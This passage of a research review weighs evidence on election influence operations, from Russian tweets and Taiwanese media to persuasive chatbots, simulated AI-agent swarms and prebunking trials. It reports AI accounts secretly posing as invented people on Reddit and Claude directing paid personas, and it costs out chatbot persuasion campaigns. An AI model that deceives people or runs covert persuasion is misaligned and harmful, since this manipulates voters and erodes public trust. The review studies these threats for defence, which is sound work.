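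The top of that interval, 0.78 points, can't be compared directly with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, because the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. (Hillary Clinton also needed Michigan and Pennsylvania, where his margins were smaller.) A rise of 0.78 points among Twitter users would be a rise of 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.16 points across the whole electorate. Even if all those voters had switched from Clinton to Trump, the margin would have changed by twice that, about a third of a point. This assumes that Wisconsin's Twitter users resembled the national sample and voted at the same rate as everyone else.

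Schroeder and colleagues say the study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That slightly overstates the turnout result, because the main analysis combined staying at home with voting for a third party and switching sides in a single measure.

The design could also have missed effects because exposure wasn't random, and people with many Russian posts in their feeds may have been changing for other reasons. A national sample of this size couldn't detect a strong effect on a small group, such as Black voters in one city, although the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency targeted Black Americans more than any other group. The study didn't measure trust in elections, and it didn't cover Facebook, where up to 126 million people may have seen the agency's material, or the theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which was a separate Russian operation. Eady and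 colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

An earlier study by Christopher Bail and colleagues also found no substantial effect among Twitter users, but it covered a single month in late 2017, after Twitter had removed many of the accounts. Together, the two studies make a large effect from the tweets unlikely, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of the Russian effort as a whole.

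### A pro-Beijing newspaper in Taiwan

*How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao 2026) reports a randomised experiment in Taiwan that produced a very different result. The experiment used articles from the China Times, a Taiwanese media group whose owner has large business interests in China. Journalists and media scholars say the group takes editorial direction from Beijing. Kao could ethically pay people to read the articles because they were already public and legal, and because polls suggested that the January 2020 presidential election would not be close.

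Software randomly assigned half the participants to a website with the group's political news, a fifth to a similar site with its entertainment news, and the rest to neither. For two weeks before the vote, readers received daily reminders and could earn about $5 by averaging three minutes a day on the site. Support for Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred, rose by 20.3 percentage points among those assigned the political news and by about 8 points in the other two groups, as undecided people made up their minds. The estimated effect of the political news was 12.2 points. Readers also became somewhat more favourable to China.

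The effect came from people without a party and from those already friendly to Beijing. Voters sceptical of China didn't move towards Han, and their opinion of China seems to have worsened. About 40% of participants were undecided a month before the election, partly because Han was an unusual candidate for his party. Kao's participants also read whole articles from a familiar outlet day after day, while most of Eady's saw a few foreign tweets among hundreds of others. The two results are compatible if repeated reading and voters' openness to persuasion both matter.

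Fewer than half of the 2,077 people who started the experiment completed the final survey, and the result on votes is based on 738 of them. When Kao assumed that the missing people were unaffected, the estimate shrank but remained positive.

Kao's extrapolation to the whole country is less convincing. Kao estimates from recent web traffic that 2.05 million people come across the China Times site by chance in two weeks, then multiplies by turnout (74.9%) and by the share of initially unsupportive readers whom the news persuaded (15.9%). That gives about 244,000 votes, or 1.7 points of Han's 38.6%. But the traffic figure counts visits, not people, so if each person visited four times, the estimate would fall to about 0.4 points. The calculation also treats someone who clicked on one link as if they had read the site daily for two weeks. Han lost by more than 18 points, so even the original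 estimate was too small to have changed the result.

### Counting messages and asking voters why they switched

Evidence from later elections in Taiwan is weaker. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected more than 2.5 million "controversial" messages from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48% more than a year earlier. By 16 November, less than two weeks before local elections, police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and passed on 145, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. A police official said it was hard to tell whether such material came from China. These figures measure activity and enforcement, and either could rise without changing what voters think.

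Zhang (2024), in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, judged that Chinese operations probably had minimal impact on the January 2024 presidential election. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing opposed, won. But his win doesn't prove that the operations had no effect, because he might have won by more without them.

In *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War*, Niven (2024) sees more cause for concern. Doublethink Lab, the Taiwanese civil society group where Niven works, asked voters whether they believed stories that Beijing had promoted. The most common reason for deserting Lai's party was a conspiracy theory about corruption and dangerous local vaccines. People who believed it also tended to be less satisfied with Taiwan's democracy. The correlation between belief and satisfaction was −0.62, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

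The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show which came first. Someone already angry with the government may readily accept a story about bad vaccines and later give it as the reason for switching. Taiwanese people also promoted the story, as Niven acknowledges, so even if it changed some votes, Beijing might not be responsible. Fewer than 10% of people in the same survey considered China trustworthy, so Beijing clearly failed at one of its aims.

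### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who had reported no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports on a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

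The court held that irregularities had distorted the campaign, citing manipulation of voters, undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI, which had given one candidate preferential exposure. These findings concern whether the contest was fair and lawful. The court did not estimate how many people had voted for Georgescu because of the campaign, and its decision didn't require an estimate.

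The intelligence reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The reports compared the methods to Russian ones but contained little proof that Moscow had directed the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the tax authority had traced one set of TikTok videos to a campaign that ended up helping Georgescu, although a rival party, the National Liberals, had paid for it.

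None of this shows how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so the campaign would have had to bring him roughly that many new voters to put him in the second round. A much smaller effect could have determined his opponent, because fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third. Romania reran the first round in May 2025 with Georgescu barred, and another nationalist, George Simion, won 41%. This suggests real demand for such a candidate, although anger at the annulment may have added to it.

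### From the laboratory to the electorate

Nobody has yet done a study like Eady's on a campaign run by persuasive chatbots. A rough estimate of what such a campaign could achieve is the immediate effect of a conversation, multiplied by the share of that effect that lasts until election day and by the share of voters who would have the conversation.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports how much a chatbot changed people's views, how much of the change lasted, and how many people would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. In the first experiment, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points, or 38%, remained five weeks later. To see who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, one of which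 offered people a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

The estimate is therefore 13 × 0.38 × 0.009 = 0.04 percentage points. The table varies one input at a time, then combines the most favourable values. The 20-point effect is close to what newer models produced on the same policy. The 4-point effect is similar to the shift towards Kamala Harris in Lin's experiment, though that used a different scale. The 10% reach is hypothetical.

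| Scenario | Immediate effect (points) | Share that lasts | Voters reached | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 13 | 38% | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| More persuasive chatbot | 20 | 38% | 0.9% | 0.07 |
| Well-known candidate | 4 | 38% | 0.9% | 0.01 |
| Conversation on the eve of the vote | 13 | 100% | 0.9% | 0.12 |
| Much wider reach | 13 | 38% | 10% | 0.49 |
| All favourable values together | 20 | 100% | 10% | 2.00 |

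Converting 0.39% of voters would have closed Trump's 2016 margin in Wisconsin, since each voter who switches sides changes the gap by two votes. The starting values produce about a ninth of that. Neither a better chatbot nor perfect timing would be enough alone to close the gap, but reaching 10% of voters would, even after most of the effect had faded.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A state that wanted to use AI to persuade people might therefore gain more from controlling a popular app than from building a more persuasive model.

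The calculation probably overstates the effect of a single conversation. It assumes that support for a policy turns into votes, although Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between changes in attitudes and changes in behaviour. It also ignores the other side's campaign. But it leaves out repetition too. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers generally accept that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure and accumulate over several. Kao's heaviest readers did shift the most, but they chose how much to read, so the extra reading may not be the cause.

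### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used the same figures to compare the cost of chatbots with that of campaign advertising.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
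| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Chatbots look cheaper than videos only because of how Chen and colleagues discounted the laboratory results. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in an experiment would survive in real life, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, and applied no discount to the chatbots. With the median, a video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also lost 86% of their effect, they would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. People who click on an advertisement and type replies are probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the fair discount for chatbots may be smaller, but the published ranking could still easily be wrong.

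An attacker would find it harder to reach enough people than to pay for the campaign. To close the gap of about 22,700 votes in Wisconsin, a campaign would have had to convert roughly 11,400 people. If the conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, that would take about 228,000 of them and cost only $600,000. But if 0.9% of viewers respond to the advertisement, 25 million adults would have to see it, and Wisconsin has about 4.5 million. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested had a larger effect. If that effect faded at the same rate, the required audience would be about a third smaller, which is still far more adults than the state has.

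### Exhaustion and distrust as the aim

Some writers on cognitive warfare reply that votes and opinions are the wrong things to measure. *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare* (Pîrlogeanu, 2026) argues that hostile operations wear down people's capacity to judge between beliefs, and that studies like Eady's find no effect because they measure whether people changed their beliefs.

In Pîrlogeanu's account, an alarming message triggers a stress response before the reader has taken in its content. That response prepares the body to fight or run, but a reader can do neither, so the tension persists. Stress that people can't control impairs the parts of the brain that handle memory and planning, so they read without remembering, put off decisions and keep checking for news. Pîrlogeanu draws these stages from laboratory research on individuals and acknowledges that nobody has tested the sequence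 on the populations in question.

Pîrlogeanu's example is Plauru, a Romanian village across the Danube from a Ukrainian port that Russian drones attacked in 2023. Ukraine said that drones had fallen on the Romanian side. Romania denied it, then confirmed two days later that fragments had landed near the village. The drones and the government's mistaken denial gave residents good reason to feel anxious and to doubt official statements, and they explain both reactions well enough without any propaganda.

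A null result on persuasion can't support the theory either, since an operation with no effect would also produce one. The theory needs predictions that distinguish it from that case. It implies that people under frequent, unpredictable threat will sleep worse, decide more slowly and become worse at telling true reports from false ones, without moving towards the attacker's views. They should also lose trust in both reliable and unreliable sources. Pîrlogeanu also expects the damage to civic life to outlast the pressure beyond some threshold.

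The available surveys only partly support the idea that influence operations erode trust in elections. Niven reports that after years of Chinese pressure, Taiwanese voters as a whole still say they trust their elections. Distrust is concentrated among voters for one opposition party, the Kuomintang, 57% of whom said they distrusted the electoral system. Two-thirds of voters for the smaller Taiwan People's Party trusted the system until their party lost, when claims of fraud spread among them. In many countries, supporters of losing parties trust elections less, with or without foreign interference. Old rumours are also easy to reuse. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud* reports that nearly half of the fraud claims the center debunked before the 2024 vote resembled ones from earlier elections.

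Threats can also increase trust. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians who trusted their president rose from 27% in December 2021 to 84% a year later, after ten months of invasion and missile attacks. Exhaustion might explain the decline since then, but so might corruption cases and disputes over conscription. Pîrlogeanu's mechanism also requires a threat that people can do nothing about, but Ukrainians could respond by fighting or volunteering.

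Researchers could test the theory properly by surveying border villages before and after drone alerts begin and comparing them with similar villages that have none. They would have to decide in advance which outcomes to measure, and separate the effect of the drones from that of messages about them. Frightening randomly chosen people would be unethical, but researchers can remove a source of stress. Before the 2020 American election, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to leave the platforms for six weeks. This had little or no effect on turnout or on whether people considered the election legitimate. The experiment is only an indirect test, because it removed friends' posts and ordinary news along with any propaganda, but it found no sign that six weeks of social media greatly damage trust.

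### The liar's dividend

When the public is distrustful, a person who has been caught can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit, which should grow as the public learns how good fakes have become.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. Their five experiments, published in 2024, involved more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real political scandal, and some then saw the politician's denial. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had watched a video of it. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, so video evidence may now do less to counter false denials.

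Warnings can have a similar effect. In experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos and no better at spotting fake ones. These experiments are the best experimental support for the idea that an operation can do damage by being discovered. Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to welcome exposure for this reason.

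Suspicion can also fall on genuine supporters. In October 2026, posters praising Puma Shen, a candidate for mayor of Taipei, spread across Facebook fan pages. A councillor from a rival party suggested that Shen's campaign had paid for them, while experts who spoke to Chew said they might be "fake support" to discredit him. Voters could not easily tell which was true, and Shen's real supporters may have looked like paid ones. There is still no good measure of how often this happens in an election or how many people it puts off voting.

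### Crises, narrow targets and commanders

Defenders of the concept of cognitive warfare argue more persuasively that an average across a population can hide an effect that matters. The contest for second place in Romania shows how few votes can sometimes decide an outcome. An operation might also need to mislead people for only a few minutes. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost about $136 billion in value before recovering within minutes. The tweet fairly clearly caused the fall, because prices dropped just after it appeared and rose again once the agency denied it. A survey the following week would probably have found no change in beliefs.

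Some targets are also much smaller than an electorate. The Chinese researchers in the Irregular Warfare Initiative survey, for example, hope to influence key decision-makers. If a campaign persuaded one in a hundred members of a 400-seat parliament, it would gain four votes, which could decide a close vote on military aid. The false story about Zelensky's yachts reached Congress, although nobody has shown that it changed a vote there.

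This reply makes the claim harder to refute, because a sceptic can't survey every minister and general. But accepting it means giving up much of the original argument. If the real danger is a forged order to one headquarters or a rumour during a bank run, there is less reason to treat the minds of whole populations as a battleground, and secure communications and quick official denials become more important. Evidence about commanders would have to come from military records, which armed forces seldom release while they still matter.

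## Models and simulations of campaigns run by AI agents

Investigators have not yet caught a large influence operation that AI agents ran mostly by themselves. Evidence about such campaigns comes from arguments, models, simulations and small experiments on parts of the process. The best-known argument appears in a paper on AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues published in Science in 2026.

### What makes a swarm

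The Science paper defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties. Its agents have lasting identities and memories. They pursue a shared aim while varying what they say and how they say it. They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, they need little human oversight, and they can work across several platforms.

An ordinary botnet repeats messages on a fixed schedule to make a topic look popular. If an operator wanted a town to oppose a new bridge, 500 bots might post the same slogan, and the platform could find them by searching for identical text. In a swarm of AI agents, one account might complain about the bridge's cost and another about harm to birds, in different styles and at different times. Both would drop any argument that the locals ignored.

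Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to join many separate communities and promote the same view in each. Members would then think that most people hold that view, including their political opponents. Some would adopt it and repeat it alongside the agents. They call these harms conditional, and more likely where platforms reward coordinated posting and rarely check who is behind an account. The table applies the paper's distinction between documented trends and projections to each step.

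| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Language models write varied, persuasive text cheaply | Documented in experiments and real campaigns |
| Agents coordinate and adapt with little supervision | Shown in simulations; projected for real campaigns |
| Communities take the agents for independent people | Projected |
| Apparent agreement changes opinions | Documented in small experiments, but not with a swarm |
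| The change spreads and affects an election or policy | Projected |

The paper overstates the case for the fourth link. It states as fact that peer norms change people's opinions more than evidence does, yet chatbots that presented facts were among the most persuasive in controlled experiments.

One of the harms in the paper doesn't depend on this chain. A swarm could send a journalist thousands of differently worded abusive messages that seem to come from separate people. The journalist might give up public life before anyone found out that the senders were fake.

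### Why false independence misleads

A crowd's judgement is more reliable than one person's only if its members make up their minds separately. Suppose 20 neighbours separately judge whether the tap water is safe, and each is right 60% of the time. Twelve say it is safe and eight say it isn't. For a reader with no prior opinion, each judgement multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The eight "unsafe" judgements cancel eight of the "safe" ones, and the remaining four make the odds 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, that the water is safe, which is a probability of 84%.

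Ten fake accounts then say the water is unsafe. A reader who treats all 30 reports as independent counts 18 for unsafe and 12 for safe. The surplus of six puts the odds that the water is unsafe at 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1 (92%). But the operator would have posted the same thing whatever was in the water, so the ten accounts add no information and the probability that the water is safe is still 84%. Real readers don't do this arithmetic, and most would trust a neighbour they know over a stranger. Genuine neighbours can mislead in the same way if eight of them have read the same post.

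Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how agreement among AI agents affects people's opinions. Each of 127 British and American adults joined a group chat with three AI agents. On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start, and least when one agent opposed them and two took their side. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

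Three opponents also make more arguments than one, so agreement may not explain the whole effect. Some participants resisted when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, because they suspected coordinated pressure. A swarm that varied its wording might avoid this reaction, but Lee and Lee didn't test one.

Adding more agents doesn't always increase their influence. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents met in random pairs over 40 rounds and described the same abstract shape. Groups in which one member in eight was an agent ended up with slightly more similar descriptions than all-human groups. Similarity was 23% lower than in all-human groups when a third of the members were agents, and 15% lower when half were. It recovered when three-quarters were agents, but in those groups the people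 were adopting the agents' way of describing the shape.

The fall in agreement looks more like the confusion Dorigoni describes than like persuasion. The result may not apply to politics, because the groups were small, nobody had a stake in the shape, and the agents had no instructions to persuade anyone. The effect also disappeared when the researchers repeated the one-third condition with a smaller model.

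### Four levels of automation

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, divides AI-enabled influence into four levels. The placements in the last column are inferences from what investigators have published.

| Level | What the AI does | Known operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | DC Weekly, Burke Institute, No Bell, Trolling Stone, Fish Food |
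| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Maintains many distinct accounts, which people largely direct | The personas for hire that Anthropic found |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Changes messages or targets as the audience responds, with less supervision | None confirmed |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also revises the campaign's intermediate aims and reassigns tasks | None; speculative |

The personas for hire come closest to level 3, because Claude directed their activity, but a commercial operator still ran them. GoLaxy's documents describe something similar to level 3, although the fake accounts in them were at an early stage. In Ethiopia, pro-government accounts have shared AI-generated videos and music in support of the country's campaign for access to the Red Sea, an example of level 1 activity.

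Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale, and expect teams of people and AI models to come first. People would supply local knowledge, judgement and trusted accounts, while models would translate and produce large amounts of content. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which hinders both attackers and the software that platforms use to detect them.

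Reach would also be limited, because only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But that minority includes many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whose views reach everyone else by radio and word of mouth. People who hear a story that way may have no sign that it began with fake accounts.

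### A model of attacker and defender

The swarm argument is mostly about public opinion, whereas *Cognitive Warfare: Definition, Framework, and Case Study* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) models a contest over decisions. It describes both sides with the same three groups of variables: objectives, capabilities and cost. Objectives are the decisions a side wants to spoil or protect, either within minutes to days ("acute") or over weeks to years ("chronic"). An attacker's capabilities are reaching an audience, crafting messages, amplifying them and adapting, while a defender's are detecting attacks, resisting them, responding and learning. Cost is what each side must spend to keep going. The two timescales interact, since people who have lost trust in officials over several years will be slower to believe a correction in a crisis.

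Rushing, Hersch and Xu measure success by the speed and quality of decisions rather than by audience reach. An analyst would record how long a staff took to confirm a fact, how often it reversed its decisions and whether it acted in time. One side has "cognitive superiority" when it keeps a lasting advantage on such measures while using fewer resources than its opponent. The term is modelled on air superiority and doesn't require control over what anyone believes.

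The case study is set in Norland, an invented country negotiating an agreement to let allied forces use its bases. After an ambiguous incident involving military supplies, a hostile power floods Norland with false stories for 72 hours. Commanders and ministers must decide whether to pause convoys, impose curfews, publicly blame someone and keep to the timetable for the agreement. The attacker wins because it can produce messages quickly and cheaply, while the defenders wait for legal review and one another's approval. Those advantages were built into the scenario and the case contains no measurements, so it shows how an analyst might use the model but doesn't test it.

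The measures could still be useful in a military exercise. Organisers could give false reports to randomly chosen staffs and compare their decisions with those of the other staffs. This would partly answer Livieratos's objection that nobody can observe what a commander would otherwise have decided. The organisers would need to judge speed and accuracy together, because a commander who pauses a convoy after an ambiguous incident may be right to do so.

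### Simulated campaigns

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network with 40 ordinary users and ten campaign agents, all of them language models. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only this goal, in a second they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held regular planning sessions. The researchers ran each version three times.

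Knowing their teammates made the agents coordinate almost as closely as planning did. The agents gave 82% of their re-shares to one another's posts when they had only the goal, 96% when they knew their teammates and 94% when they planned. Nobody had told them how to cooperate, although their training data probably described such tactics. Coordination led ordinary users to re-share each campaign post more often, from an average of 0.75 times in the first version to 1.19 times in the third. But the number of comments stayed about the same, and the audience became no more diverse. The study measured how far a hashtag spread and did not test whether anyone's beliefs changed.

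In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) modeled beliefs in a simulation with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 campaign agents. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching one that had no campaign agents. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

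These figures depend on a formula the researchers chose. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, the software multiplies the post's persuasiveness, as rated by a language model, by the civilian's trust in the source, a personal weight, a discount for repetition, an update rate and the rater's confidence. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.8, the civilian's score moves by 0.016 points. An update rate of 0.2 would double that to 0.032. A large enough change in the settings could therefore make the same campaign look trivial or alarming. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They offer the simulator for tracing a campaign from each post to its effect and for testing assumptions one at a time.

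In a third simulation, people directed the bots. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which 108 teams of Australian students tried to swing a fictional election among 4,000 AI citizens. The bots wrote about 7 million posts, roughly 60% of the platform's content. Most teams relied on volume, which the scoring encouraged. When a citizen changed its mind, credit went to every team whose posts it had recently read, so a team that posted constantly could score for changes it hadn't caused.

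| Simulation | Campaign accounts | Simulated public |
|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | 10 | 40 |
| Olejnik and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Vassar and colleagues | Up to 41 for each of 108 teams | 4,000 |

All three simulations have at least one campaign account for every ten members of the public. In Olejnik's simulation, about half the civilians interacted with a campaign account, whereas the median American in Eady's study had no Russian posts in their feed. The simulations therefore model what might happen after a campaign has found an audience, which most real operators have failed to do.

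### Simulated people and real ones

A simulation is a guide to real campaigns only if its public behaves like a real one. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, gave people and language models the same task. They assigned each of 25 positions in a grid a starting statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely accept, and rewrote it.

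The researchers scored final disagreement from 0 (all statements on the same side) to 1 (an even split between the two sides). The all-human grid ended at 0.45, the AI grids at 0.36 on average, and a mixed grid at 0.20. The human and mixed grids ran only once, and 0.45 is within the AI grids' margin of error, so these results don't establish that AI agents agree too readily.

The instructions made a clearer difference. When the researchers asked the models for their own opinion instead of the group's likely view, disagreement rose to 0.57. This change in wording alone moved the simulated society from less divided than the human one to more divided. A researcher trying to predict how real people would respond would have to know in advance which wording was right.

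Simulated people may also be too similar to one another. In the experiment with the abstract shape, Chen and colleagues found that the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the humans' before any of them had interacted. Simulators give each agent a different personality to counter this, but the agents still share the underlying model's training. A message that works on one agent may therefore work on more of the others than it would among real people.

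### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that AI makes content cheaper but doesn't give people more time to read it. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier wrote in 2023 that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does, so additional false stories would mostly go unread. In the students' contest, bots produced about 250,000 posts a day for 4,000 citizens. A human population would have ignored nearly all of them. Rival swarms would also compete for the same attention.

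The cost of accounts is a weaker objection. University of Cambridge researchers who track what sellers charge to verify fake accounts reported in 2025 that the average price per account was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. At the US price, verifying a thousand accounts would cost $260. Attracting an audience is harder than getting accounts, as the Rybar-linked posts showed.

Platforms can also remove accounts. Each removal sets a swarm back more than a botnet, because an identity with a year of history takes a year to replace. However, Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to limit swarms without eliminating them, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, while a mass departure of users would threaten the business.

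A field experiment on the discussion site Reddit supports the sceptics' doubts about simple methods. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave awards to randomly chosen users from an account that looked human or one that was openly a bot, and gave none to a control group. Across 2,442 cases, the awards didn't make people post more. Awards that a bot said it had allocated by lottery seemed to make people post less, but this could be chance because the researchers ran many comparisons. They caution that bots that can hold a conversation might have more influence.

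Another Reddit experiment suggests that they might. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported in a draft, which they withheld from publication after protests, that the accounts changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters. However, the forum's members had asked strangers to argue with them, and the accounts did not work together as a swarm would.

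## Trials of defences

Defences against manipulation either change how people judge what they see or change what reaches them. Researchers have tested training for individuals far more often than changes to platforms, because they can recruit participants themselves but need a company's cooperation to alter its news feed.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones but also reject all the true ones. A trial that uses only false headlines can't distinguish this person from a good judge. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates discrimination (how well people tell true from false) from response bias (how readily they call any headline false).

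Suppose that before any training, people call 60% of false headlines false, but also 30% of true ones. The usual measure of discrimination, or how well people tell the two kinds apart, is d′ ("d-prime"). It converts both rates into positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them. Here 60% lies 0.25 standard deviations above the middle of the curve and 30% lies 0.52 below it, so d′ is about 0.8.

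| Group | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |
| After training that improves judgement | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 75% | 46% | 0.8 |

The suspicious group catches the most false headlines, but only because it rejects nearly half of the true ones too. If hostile operations aim to leave people unsure of everything, as du Cluzel and Dorigoni believe, this kind of training would help the attacker.

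Inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it. Researchers disagree about whether it helps people tell misinformation from reliable information or only makes them more suspicious of both. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos helped people tell the two apart without making them more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more suspicious but no more accurate, and that only paying them for correct answers improved their accuracy.

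Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls Simchon's paper a direct rebuttal to an earlier re-analysis of just eight studies. Simchon's is the larger of the two rival meta-analyses, though its authors include Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who helped to develop some of the best-known inoculation videos. Part of the difficulty is that trials differ in what counts as a right answer. In many, participants must separate manipulative posts from neutral ones, but a manipulative post can be true.

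### Inoculation videos on YouTube and Instagram

A typical inoculation video warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explains the technique, and shows a harmless example. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five such 90-second videos on about 6,500 Americans. Viewers got better at recognising the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Their ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones improved less, by 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations in the first five experiments.

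The team then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Nearly a million people watched for at least 30 seconds, and within a day YouTube showed some of them a headline and asked which technique it used. A comparison group who had not seen the videos answered the same question, bringing the total to 22,632 answers. Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than the comparison group, just below the smallest effect the team had decided in advance would be worth finding. Each view cost about $0.05, so if 5% means five more people in every hundred, the campaign spent about a dollar for each extra person who could name the technique a day later.

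All six test headlines contained a manipulation technique, so the YouTube result can't show whether viewers had also become more suspicious of ordinary headlines. One of the "manipulative" headlines was about an airline's heartwarming treatment of its passengers, and the video made no difference to viewers' answers about it.

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, an Instagram study from January 2026, reports a much larger effect. A 19-second video about emotional manipulation reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. In a poll afterwards, 60% of viewers spotted the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later the gap was still 22 percentage points.

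The design makes that gap hard to interpret. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow full randomisation, and the researchers polled only people who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of those it reached. Fewer than 1% of those viewers answered. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at spotting it, and any such difference would still be there five months later. The advertisement cost $8.25 per thousand appearances, or about 15 cents for each time someone watched at least half the video.

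The best recent evidence comes from Europe, where Google ran a prebunking campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, later showed the videos to randomly chosen members of a sample of 19,735 people aged 45 and over. The effects were small, about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. The video on scapegoating widened the gap between participants' ratings of manipulative and ordinary posts by only about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, from 0.63 points without it. The videos didn't make people rate ordinary posts as more manipulative, which is good evidence against the charge that they merely spread suspicion. Versions cut to 20 seconds worked less consistently than the 50-second originals.

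Inoculation works better on some subjects than on others. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that a message about checking accuracy helped people slightly with false statements in favour of delaying climate action, but not with the other three types of statement tested.

### From a quiz to a news feed

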